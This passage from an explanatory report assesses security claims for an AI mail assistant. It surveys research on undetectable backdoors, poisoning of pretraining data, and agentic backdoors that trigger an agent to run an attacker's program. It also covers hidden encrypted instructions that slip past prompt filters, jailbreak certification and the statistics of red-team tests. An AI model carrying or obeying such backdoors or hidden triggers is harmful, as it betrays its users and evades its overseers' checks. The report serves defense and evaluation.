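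In separate tests on single layers, the planted list gave outputs of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower than 0.03. For a backdoor this strong, the statistical guarantee no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that the backdoor is still computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it.

Language models learn their first layer, so this theorem does not cover the mail assistant. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider class of models using obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is extremely hard to understand. A firm that obfuscates a model, perhaps to protect its trade secrets, can also include a signature-based backdoor that no efficient tester can detect from the weights. Language models'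 inputs have no spare digits to alter, so the construction hides the signal in ordinary-looking text. The result requires honest suppliers to obfuscate their models too, so it does not apply to a buyer who insists on a model without obfuscation. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider them far from practical.

### No detector for every backdoor

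All these constructions assume that some mathematical problem is hard, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) needs no such assumption. In its setting, an attacker replaces some of the training examples with examples from a different source, and a detector has to decide whether this happened. The detector's job is easier than it would be in practice, because it is given the whole training set and an exact description of what clean data look like.

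Even then, if the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. If the number is finite, a detector with error rate α needs a training set of at least roughly

N ≈ √(β |X| ln(1/2α)),

where |X| is the number of possible examples and β (a different quantity from the distortion above) is the overlap allowed between the attacker's examples and clean ones. For greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, |X| is 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, so for ordinary values of α and β the training set would need around 10⁹⁴⁴ pictures.

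Like Rice's theorem, this "no free lunch" theorem rules out only a single method that works in every case. Detectors aimed at particular kinds of backdoor are still possible, and Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that some work. If the attacker's examples could never occur in clean data, β is zero and the obstacle disappears. Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all published defences have been tested only on backdoored models. A detector that always raised the alarm would get a perfect score in such a test, so a buyer should ask how often a detector flags clean models.

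### The limits of prompt filters

An owner who can't find a trigger in the model might try to block it with a filter that reads each email before the model does. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter of this kind can work.

The proof uses the random choices that a language model makes when it writes. If an attacker replaces those choices with an encrypted message, the text still reads normally, because well-encrypted data look random. A reader who knows which model produced the text can work backwards to the choices and recover the encrypted message. Decrypting it requires solving a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a long series of steps to solve, even with extra processors. The proof constructs a model that recovers and decrypts the message, then obeys the request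 hidden in it. A filter that must finish much sooner than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot distinguish the attacker's text from innocent text.

If the attacker and the model share a secret key, the result extends to filters with any polynomial running time. Ball and colleagues also describe a case in which a filter on the model's outputs fails, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. In that case, whether an output is harmful depends on a standard that neither the model nor the filter can access.

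One objection is that nobody would build such a model by accident. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million through contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by using a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical. That is a good reason to take the proof seriously, but it is not evidence that filters fail in this way on the models people use, which would treat these emails as the dull messages they appear to be.

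The theorem shows that a filter using little compute cannot protect users of an untrusted model from the model's supplier. The filter in the theorem has no access to the model's internal states, so the theorem does not rule out methods that use them.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

Most of these proofs assume a malicious trainer. An outsider can also plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means putting harmful examples where a developer will collect them. Developers train language models on text from the public web, so an attacker may only need to publish such examples online.

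Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. In this joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

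The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in attacks on the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

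Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. The team did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for three small models, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. With 32 attempts per request, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the harmful command at least once for 92.7% of requests containing this trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. With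 a trigger made of rare symbols, the rate for the largest model was only 10.5%.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks and never produced the harmful command on a test set of ordinary requests, so these tests did not reveal the backdoor. But it is not undetectable in the cryptographers' sense, because a tester who happened to use a file path with the right company name would probably trigger it within a few dozen attempts. The attack used far more poison than Souly and colleagues did, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. Hu and colleagues still saw some successes at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

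### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how an owner might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking them for germs.

The simplest example is a program P that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and uses P to compute x + u, then y − u, then the sum of the two answers. The u cancels out. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never finds out which inputs P gets wrong.

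The same idea can protect a model whose supplier has corrupted its answer for one chosen input. The defender combines the model's answers to random related inputs instead of using its answer to that input. Adding noise to the input, a common defence against adversarial examples, is weaker because a malicious supplier can corrupt all the nearby inputs too.

The method needs a known mathematical relation between the right answers to different inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have proofs for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simply structured functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody has shown that identifying junk email fits any of these cases, let alone choosing an assistant's reply.

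For language models, the evidence is experimental. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied eight backdoors in six models in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026). They trained each model to ignore one trigger and then tested the others. In one model with 8 billion parameters, removing a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers had no such effect. The researchers suggest that developers could plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

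The results were uneven, however. Backdoors that made the model produce a fixed sentence mostly remained after other kinds were removed. All eight triggers also consisted of three unusual words in a row, so a real attacker's trigger might differ more from the defender's than these did from each other. An owner who used the method could not tell whether it had removed an unknown backdoor.

### What the owner can say about hidden triggers

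The owner should not make the sixth claim as it stands. No feasible amount of black-box testing can support it against a supplier who uses the signature construction, and for some types of network, examining the weights doesn't help either. The proofs show that a clean test result would look the same if the supplier had planted such a backdoor. They don't show that the mail assistant has one, or that suppliers plant them.

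The owner could make the narrower claim that testers looked for certain kinds of backdoor with a named detector, and report how many planted backdoors the detector finds and how often it wrongly flags clean models. Such testing would be useful against careless attackers and known methods, including some kinds of data poisoning.

Evidence about how a model was trained can rule out some hidden behaviour that testing misses. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure, using random numbers that the buyer provided or helped to generate. That would stop the supplier from hiding a backdoor in the random numbers. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the approach is hard to apply when the buyer is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers.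 The proof also wouldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents in the agreed data.

An address check in ordinary code would still stop the model from mailing a stranger directly, no matter who planted a trigger or how well they hid it.

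## Proofs and coverage measures for individual networks

The fourth claim about the mail assistant is that no small change to a message changes how the junk filter classifies it. Trying every change of up to three words in a single 100-word message would take a computer about five years, so the owner needs a method that can check huge numbers of altered messages at once. Verification is the attempt to produce a certificate, a mathematical proof that a network's output keeps a stated property for every input in a stated region. Coverage measures are less ambitious and estimate how thoroughly a set of tests has exercised a network's neurons, the small units that make up its layers.

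### Local robustness

The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

so no input within distance ε of x changes the answer. Anyone who makes such a claim has to say how they measure distance. For text it could be the number of replaced words. For pictures it is often the largest change to any single brightness value. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of these values, each from 0 to 255. If every value may move by up to two steps, there are about 10²¹⁴⁷ altered pictures, and few people could tell any of them from the original.

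Local robustness means that the network's answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. For example, a junk filter that lets every message through is perfectly robust but catches no junk. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and for which they can also prove robustness.

### Why exact checking is hard

Most verification work concerns networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs the sum of its weighted inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so it is either on or off. If a verifier fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a linear formula, and standard methods quickly show whether any input in the region changes the answer. But a network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of states.

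Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact checking of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recount. The proof uses 3-SAT, a type of puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions such as "a, or not b, or c". Anyone can turn such a puzzle into a network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and for the condition above one ReLU neuron is enough to compute

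min(1, a + (1 − b) + c).

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For each input x, two more neurons compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero only if x is 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero rules out all other values. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some set of input values gives every condition the value 1 and each of these extra quantities the value 0.

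A verifier that was exact and fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, along with thousands of scheduling and planning problems that reduce to 3-SAT. Computer scientists generally believe no algorithm can do this. But like Rice's theorem, the result is about the worst case, and many real networks are much easier to check.

### Bound propagation

Most verifiers calculate with ranges instead of single values, so they don't have to try every combination. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron, layer by layer. If the final range rules out a change of verdict, the proof is complete.

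The ranges always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the second computes z = y₁ + y₂. Interval propagation gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore −4 to 4 for z. In fact z = 2x₁, so its true range is −2 to 2. The method doesn't account for the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. If a filter classified a message as junk whenever z was above −3, interval propagation could not prove that the verdict was stable, even though z is always above −3.

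A better method, CROWN, keeps track of these dependencies by bounding the output with linear formulas in the original inputs. A ReLU neuron is not linear, so CROWN encloses it between two straight lines. If the neuron's sum s can lie anywhere from l (negative) to u (positive), then

λs ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. The verifier can adjust λ for each neuron to make the final bounds as tight as possible.

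Both methods are sound but incomplete, which means they never prove a false claim but sometimes return "unknown". A complete verifier then uses branch and bound. It picks a neuron that could be either on or off, treats the two cases separately, and recalculates the bounds, which are now tighter. It repeats this until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Memory is another limit. In one of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests, a network with a single very wide hidden layer had about 4 gigabytes of weights, but checking it took almost 27 gigabytes of graphics processor memory. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. But for deeper networks, this version had to use intervals in places, and the bounds became far too loose to be useful. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged but saved less memory.

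### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The best public record of progress is an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for thirteen tools. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable linear bounds with branch and bound. The table gives some of its results.

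| Task | Parameters | Values in each input | Proved | Refuted | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Pictures in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Large picture classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

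The collision-warning networks have 300 neurons each. When researchers first checked them, some questions took days to answer, and the checks for others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a time limit of under two minutes per question.

The figure of 138 million parameters is less impressive than it looks, because some of the questions about that network allowed changes to only a single pixel, and a small region is easier to check. α,β-CROWN failed to resolve more than a third of the questions about the vision transformers, which are nearly 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply varying quantities together, and the results are hard to enclose between straight lines. Another tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 transformer questions. But a false "proved" could easily have gone unnoticed, because the α,β-CROWN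 team, which proposed these questions, had filtered out most of those with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list several picture classifiers trained to make proofs easier. The best one for changes of up to 2 steps in each brightness value labelled 84% of test pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66%. For the best one at up to 8 steps, these figures were 57% and 35%.

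A failed attempt at a proof can still be useful if it finds a counterexample, which is an attack that the developer can study. On 45 questions about networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and no proofs.

The tools contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or that lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN was one of the eight, with a single error. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers had AI write the code. A false "refuted" is much easier to detect than a false "proved", because anyone can run a counterexample through the network. A false "proved" can be detected only if another tool finds a counterexample or the people who wrote the question planted one. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

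Verifiers also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding can differ between types of hardware, so the same network can give different answers on different machines when an input is near a decision boundary.

### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them, and returns the most common answer. The method doesn't analyse the network's layers, so it works for networks of any size. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who published it in 2019.

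Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) about −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01,

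R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16.

To see why, suppose an attacker moves the input by a distance d. The cloud of noisy copies moves the same distance, which is d/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the probability of the most common answer, measured in standard deviations, falls by d/σ and that of the runner-up rises by the same amount, so the two are equal when d = R. The defender needs no other information about the network.

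R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker can stay within a radius of 1.16 by turning one black value fully white, or by changing all 150,528 values of a large picture by about 0.003 each, which is less than one step out of 255. A sticky note that changes 1,200 values by 0.5 each produces a distance of about 17, far outside that radius.

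The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network, and the defender has to run the network many times for each input. More noise increases σ but makes the copies harder to recognise, which lowers pA. Since pA and pB are estimated from a sample, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%.

### Smoothing for words

Nobody can add 0.3 to the word "invoice", so smoothing for text needs another kind of noise. One option is to hide most of the words. Suppose the junk filter judges many copies of a 100-word message, each showing only 10 words chosen at random, and the majority decides. If an attacker replaces three words, the probability that a copy shows none of them is

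(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 0.73.

The attacker can therefore affect at most about 27% of the copies. If 80% of the copies of the original message are classified as junk, at least 52% still will be, no matter which three words the attacker replaces or what the new words are.

The filter is less accurate because it has to recognise junk from a tenth of the message. Showing it more words would help, but would quickly destroy the guarantee. If each copy showed 70 of the 100 words, any given word would appear in 70% of the copies, so an attacker who replaced one word might be able to change the majority.

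This is a problem for Cheng and colleagues, who recommend keeping 70% of the tokens and report certificates for several changed tokens at that setting. These certificates do not follow from their argument, because they derive a stricter condition in the proof than they state in the theorem, and no message could meet the stricter condition at that setting. A buyer offered a certificate should ask who has checked the proof.

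### Certificates for language models

No one has verified the behaviour of a large language model over all messages. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that practical proofs need a set of inputs with some structure, because nobody can try every text up to a given length. Existing certificates cover much narrower claims.

Some proofs concern small classifiers that work alongside a language model. The 2026 competition included two networks of about 4,000 parameters each, prepared with a method from *NLP verification* by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues. One dealt with questions about whether a chatbot is human, the other with medical queries. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the small network classifies. The researchers generated reworded versions of each sentence, drew the smallest box around their embeddings,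 and asked whether every point in the box got the right label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662.

Such a proof covers every point in the box, but an attacker's rewording may fall outside it. A refutation is also hard to interpret, because the point the tool found may not correspond to any actual sentence.

Other certificates, such as those in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025), cover replacing words with synonyms. According to *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024), earlier verifiers for text mostly handled changes that keep the message the same length. An attacker who can insert a sentence can break both restrictions.

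GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, is the largest language model in these attempts to bound behaviour from the weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's next token stays the same under tiny changes to the embeddings of a short text. With a radius of 0.002, the method approved 40% of the samples, but replacing a word would move the embedding much further. The method also falls short of a proof because it multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Some approvals were wrong with a factor of 1.5. A factor of 2 removed all the errors in the test, but this experimental result does not rule out errors on other inputs.

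*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that most guarantees for current models concern software around the model. One example is Erase-and-Check, by Kumar and colleagues. Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a forbidden request to get it past a safety filter. Erase-and-Check runs the filter on the whole message, then on the message without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these 21 versions is the original request. If the filter blocks that request on its own, the attack fails, whichever of the 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings the attacker chose. However, harmless messages are more likely to set off a false alarm, because the filter checks 21 versions of each. The guarantee also does not cover requests that the attacker has entirely reworded or encrypted.

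SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and goes by the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal guarantee. For example, if each altered copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, there is a 99.4% chance that at least half of ten copies will do so. But calculating each copy's chance requires assuming that the attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls gradually instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a measured rate of decline for two known attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it may not hold for new attacks because it depends on how known ones behave.

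*CluCERT* (2025), which also uses smoothing, calculates its radius on a filtered version of the text, so a buyer would need to find out which changes to the original message the radius covers.

*BEAVER* (2025) explores the possible responses of a model to one fixed prompt and adds up their probabilities. Suppose responses with a total probability of 70% are safe, responses with a total probability of 1% leak a secret, and the program has not yet examined the rest. The probability of a leak is then between 1% and 30%, and the range narrows as the search continues. These bounds are certain, unlike statistical bounds from a sample, but they apply only to that prompt, and changing a word of it means starting again. The method worked on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

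### Attacks outside the certified region

A certificate covers only changes within a set region, and an attacker has no reason to stay there. A spammer who fails by changing three words can rewrite the whole message. The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues published in 2020, makes changes to a picture that are large by the usual measures of distance but look natural to people. The network then gives a wrong answer, and the altered picture can even receive a certificate, because the network gives the same wrong answer for all pictures close to it.

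The region can also be too large. Replacing only the account number in a genuine invoice is a tiny change that turns the message into fraud. A good filter should change its verdict here, but the fourth claim holds only if the verdict stays the same.

The more basic problem for the assistant's replies is still the lack of a specification. A junk filter has only two labels, but a verifier has no formula for which replies are harmful or reveal private information. BEAVER uses a separate program to judge each response, so its bounds are only as meaningful as that program's judgments.

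Defenders of verification can reply that even a narrow proof rules out an entire class of attack, including attacks nobody has thought of. Ordinary testing can't do that. An attacker who has to rewrite a message completely may also need more time, or may lose the wording that made the fraud convincing. This argument seems right when the region matches a real limit on the attacker. The aircraft networks, for example, have five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a region can cover every situation of a certain kind. The competition also includes controllers that are checked for every state within set limits. For email, distance is a much poorer guide to what an attacker can do.

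### Neuron coverage and surprise

When testers cannot obtain a proof, they still want to know how thorough their tests have been. For ordinary software, they often count the lines of code that the tests have run. This doesn't help with a neural network, because almost any input runs all of its code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one test input. On three networks that read handwritten digits, the standard set of 10,000 test pictures covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons.

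Full neuron coverage is still very far from testing everything. Two inputs could in principle cover all 300 neurons of a small network while testing only two of the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of active and inactive neurons. Some later, more detailed measures divide each neuron's range into sections and count how many the tests have reached, while others check for neuron outputs outside the range seen in training.

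Surprise adequacy compares the network's activity on a test input with its activity on the training data, and treats the input as more surprising the more the two differ. Testers can divide the range of surprise into sections and check that their tests include inputs from each. For the junk filter, the tests would include both ordinary messages and ones unlike anything in its training data.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examine a leading recent measure based on how widely neurons' outputs vary. They show that adding tests can lower the score. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger set tests more. The measure's designers avoid this by ignoring tests that would lower the score, but this makes the score depend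 on the order of the tests. If the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first, the final score is 62.5; if they come last, it is 100. In experiments, changing the order reduced the score by up to 10.42%.

### Who decides that an output is wrong

A test needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024), a technical report from the European telecommunications standards body, identifies providing one as a particular difficulty with AI, because testers don't know all the right answers in advance. Someone can label 1,000 emails by hand, but not the millions that an automatic tool generates.

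Two techniques in the report do not need labels. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For instance, adding a blank line to the end of an email should not affect whether it is junk. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, even if the tester can't say which. This is a hypertest, since it judges two runs together. It is difficult to choose changes that preserve the right answer, as the invoice example shows.

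In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and looks for disagreement. DeepXplore automates this by searching for inputs that make similar networks disagree and also activate neurons that earlier tests did not. Disagreement shows that at least one network is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because networks trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

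The report also mentions a simpler check for outputs that are not numbers, which indicate a fault whatever the input. None of these methods detects a fluent, plausible reply that reveals private information. The ETSI report covers only the AI component, not tests of how it works with the rest of the system, so it would not cover leaks through image URLs either.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

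Several groups have tested whether coverage is a useful guide. They mostly report correlations on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means two quantities always rise together and 0 means no such relationship.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared the coverage of a test set with the robustness of the networks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with one robustness measure and no significant correlation with another. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each, with different shares of adversarial examples. Sets with a larger share tended to have lower coverage on a more elaborate coverage measure (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) counted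 the faults that different test sets found and concluded that these counts were rarely significantly correlated with coverage.

However, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) found that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often. This measure focuses on the parts of a network picked out by a fault-locating method, so the result does not support exercising as many neurons as possible.

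*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared tests that aim for coverage with attacks that use the network's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would affect the output. The gradient-based attacks uncovered defects more effectively, but retraining a network on them did not repair the defects that the coverage-based tests had found. A tester with white-box access should therefore begin with gradient-based attacks and can still use coverage to generate inputs of a different kind, but should not treat a high coverage score as evidence that the network is secure.

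### When to stop testing

The studies give no reason to believe that a network is safer when tests cover 90% of its neurons than when they cover 60%. Coverage appeals to managers because it seems to offer a rule for when to stop testing, such as "test until 90% of neurons are covered". The measure that Kim and colleagues examine has no maximum, so it can't provide even an arbitrary percentage target.

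The ETSI report also lists stopping criteria based on robustness. One is the Lipschitz constant, a limit K on how much the network can magnify any change to its input. If the filter's score is 2 points away from the opposite verdict and K is 10, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the verdict. For large networks, K is usually hard to calculate exactly, and a safe upper limit may be so high that the guarantee is useless. One method in the ETSI report estimates K from samples, which is easier but is not a proof. Developers can also train a network to have a low K, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* reports that this makes models less accurate and still yields only small certified regions.

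### What the owner can claim about small changes

The fourth claim is achievable if the owner narrows it. For a small junk filter, a verifier may be able to prove it for particular messages and a limited set of synonyms. For a larger filter, the owner could use the vote on copies with hidden words. If the language model itself decides what is junk, voting is the only one of these options currently practical, and it would require running the model many times for every email.

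Either way, the proof applies to one message at a time. For each junk message that reached the firm last month, the owner could certify that the filter will catch every copy with up to three words replaced. That would help against spammers who make small changes to a message that already works. For a new message, a certificate shows only that similar messages would get the same verdict, which may be wrong.

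The owner could defend a claim such as "For 70% of last month's junk messages, the filter gives the correct verdict, and replacing any three words would not change it." The 70% is invented, and the owner would have to measure the real figure. They should publish it with the share of genuine mail that the filter blocks, because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

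## Sampling tests and the meaning of a clean result

The second claim about the mail assistant is that fewer than one in a thousand attacks from a stated set succeeds. The owner can test this by sending the assistant attacks drawn at random from the set and counting the successes. A test in which no attack succeeds is a null result. Owners like to report null results, but they rarely say how low a success rate the test supports. A short calculation gives this rate if some assumptions hold.

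### What zero successes show

Let p be the chance that an attack drawn from the set succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

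p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 520 attempts, the size of AdvBench, a popular public collection of harmful requests, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound can be approximated as p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983.

The bound means that if the rate were higher than 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the owner had reason to believe before the test.

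Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests of language models. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security-testing firm with a commercial interest in how people judge such tests, but readers can check the results with a calculator. If the true rate is exactly one in a thousand, the chance of a clean run of 520 attempts is 0.999⁵²⁰, or about 59%. An assistant that narrowly fails to meet the second claim would therefore pass this test more often than not. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 2,995 attempts, and to below 1% takes 4,603.

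A test in which one attack succeeds needs about 4,740 attempts to support the same bound as a clean run of 2,995. The owner also has to report every run. If attacks on an assistant succeed one time in a thousand and a team tests it three times, with 520 new attacks each time, there is a 93% chance that at least one run is clean. Kaur recommends that testers publish their plan and criteria in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the clean run afterwards.

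### The same arithmetic for the attacker

If the true rate is at the upper bound of 0.57%, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 6% chance (0.9943⁵⁰⁰) of failing every time, and so about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

The two figures are close to 5% and 95% because the bound is the success rate at which 520 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A clean run of any length therefore leaves open the possibility that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did has a 95% chance of getting in. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of getting in, the testers need a clean run of about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will make. For an attacker who makes 500 attempts, which a spammer can send in minutes, that is about 29,200.

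The second claim is therefore weaker than it sounds. It is true if the success rate is just under one in a thousand, but at that rate 500 independent attempts have a 39% chance of at least one success.

### How much a null result should change anyone's mind

Kaur mainly asks how strongly a clean run favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose the owner is undecided between a success rate of one in a thousand and a rate half as high. A clean run of 520 tests has a 59% chance under the first hypothesis and a 77% chance under the second. Dividing the first chance by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.77, which multiplies the owner's odds on the higher rate. An owner who began with even odds would now give the higher rate a probability of about 44%, only slightly below the 50% they started with.

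For a higher rate p and a lower rate rp, the likelihood ratio of a clean run is

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ.

Kaur also expresses evidence in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds. The clean run of 520 provides 0.38 bits.

The formula can be solved for the number of attempts needed to shift the odds by a given amount. The table compares each rate with a rate half as high, and shows part of what Kaur calls the claims ladder. The ladder's lowest rung, which the table omits, is an upper bound on the rate. A clean run of any length supports such a bound.

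| What a clean run would achieve | Rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a system at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

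How strict the test should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the owner starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, a clean result should cut those odds a hundredfold.

The table also shows where sampling stops being useful. If testers can afford at most N attempts, a clean run cannot reduce the odds to a fraction τ of what they were unless the rate is above roughly

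−ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

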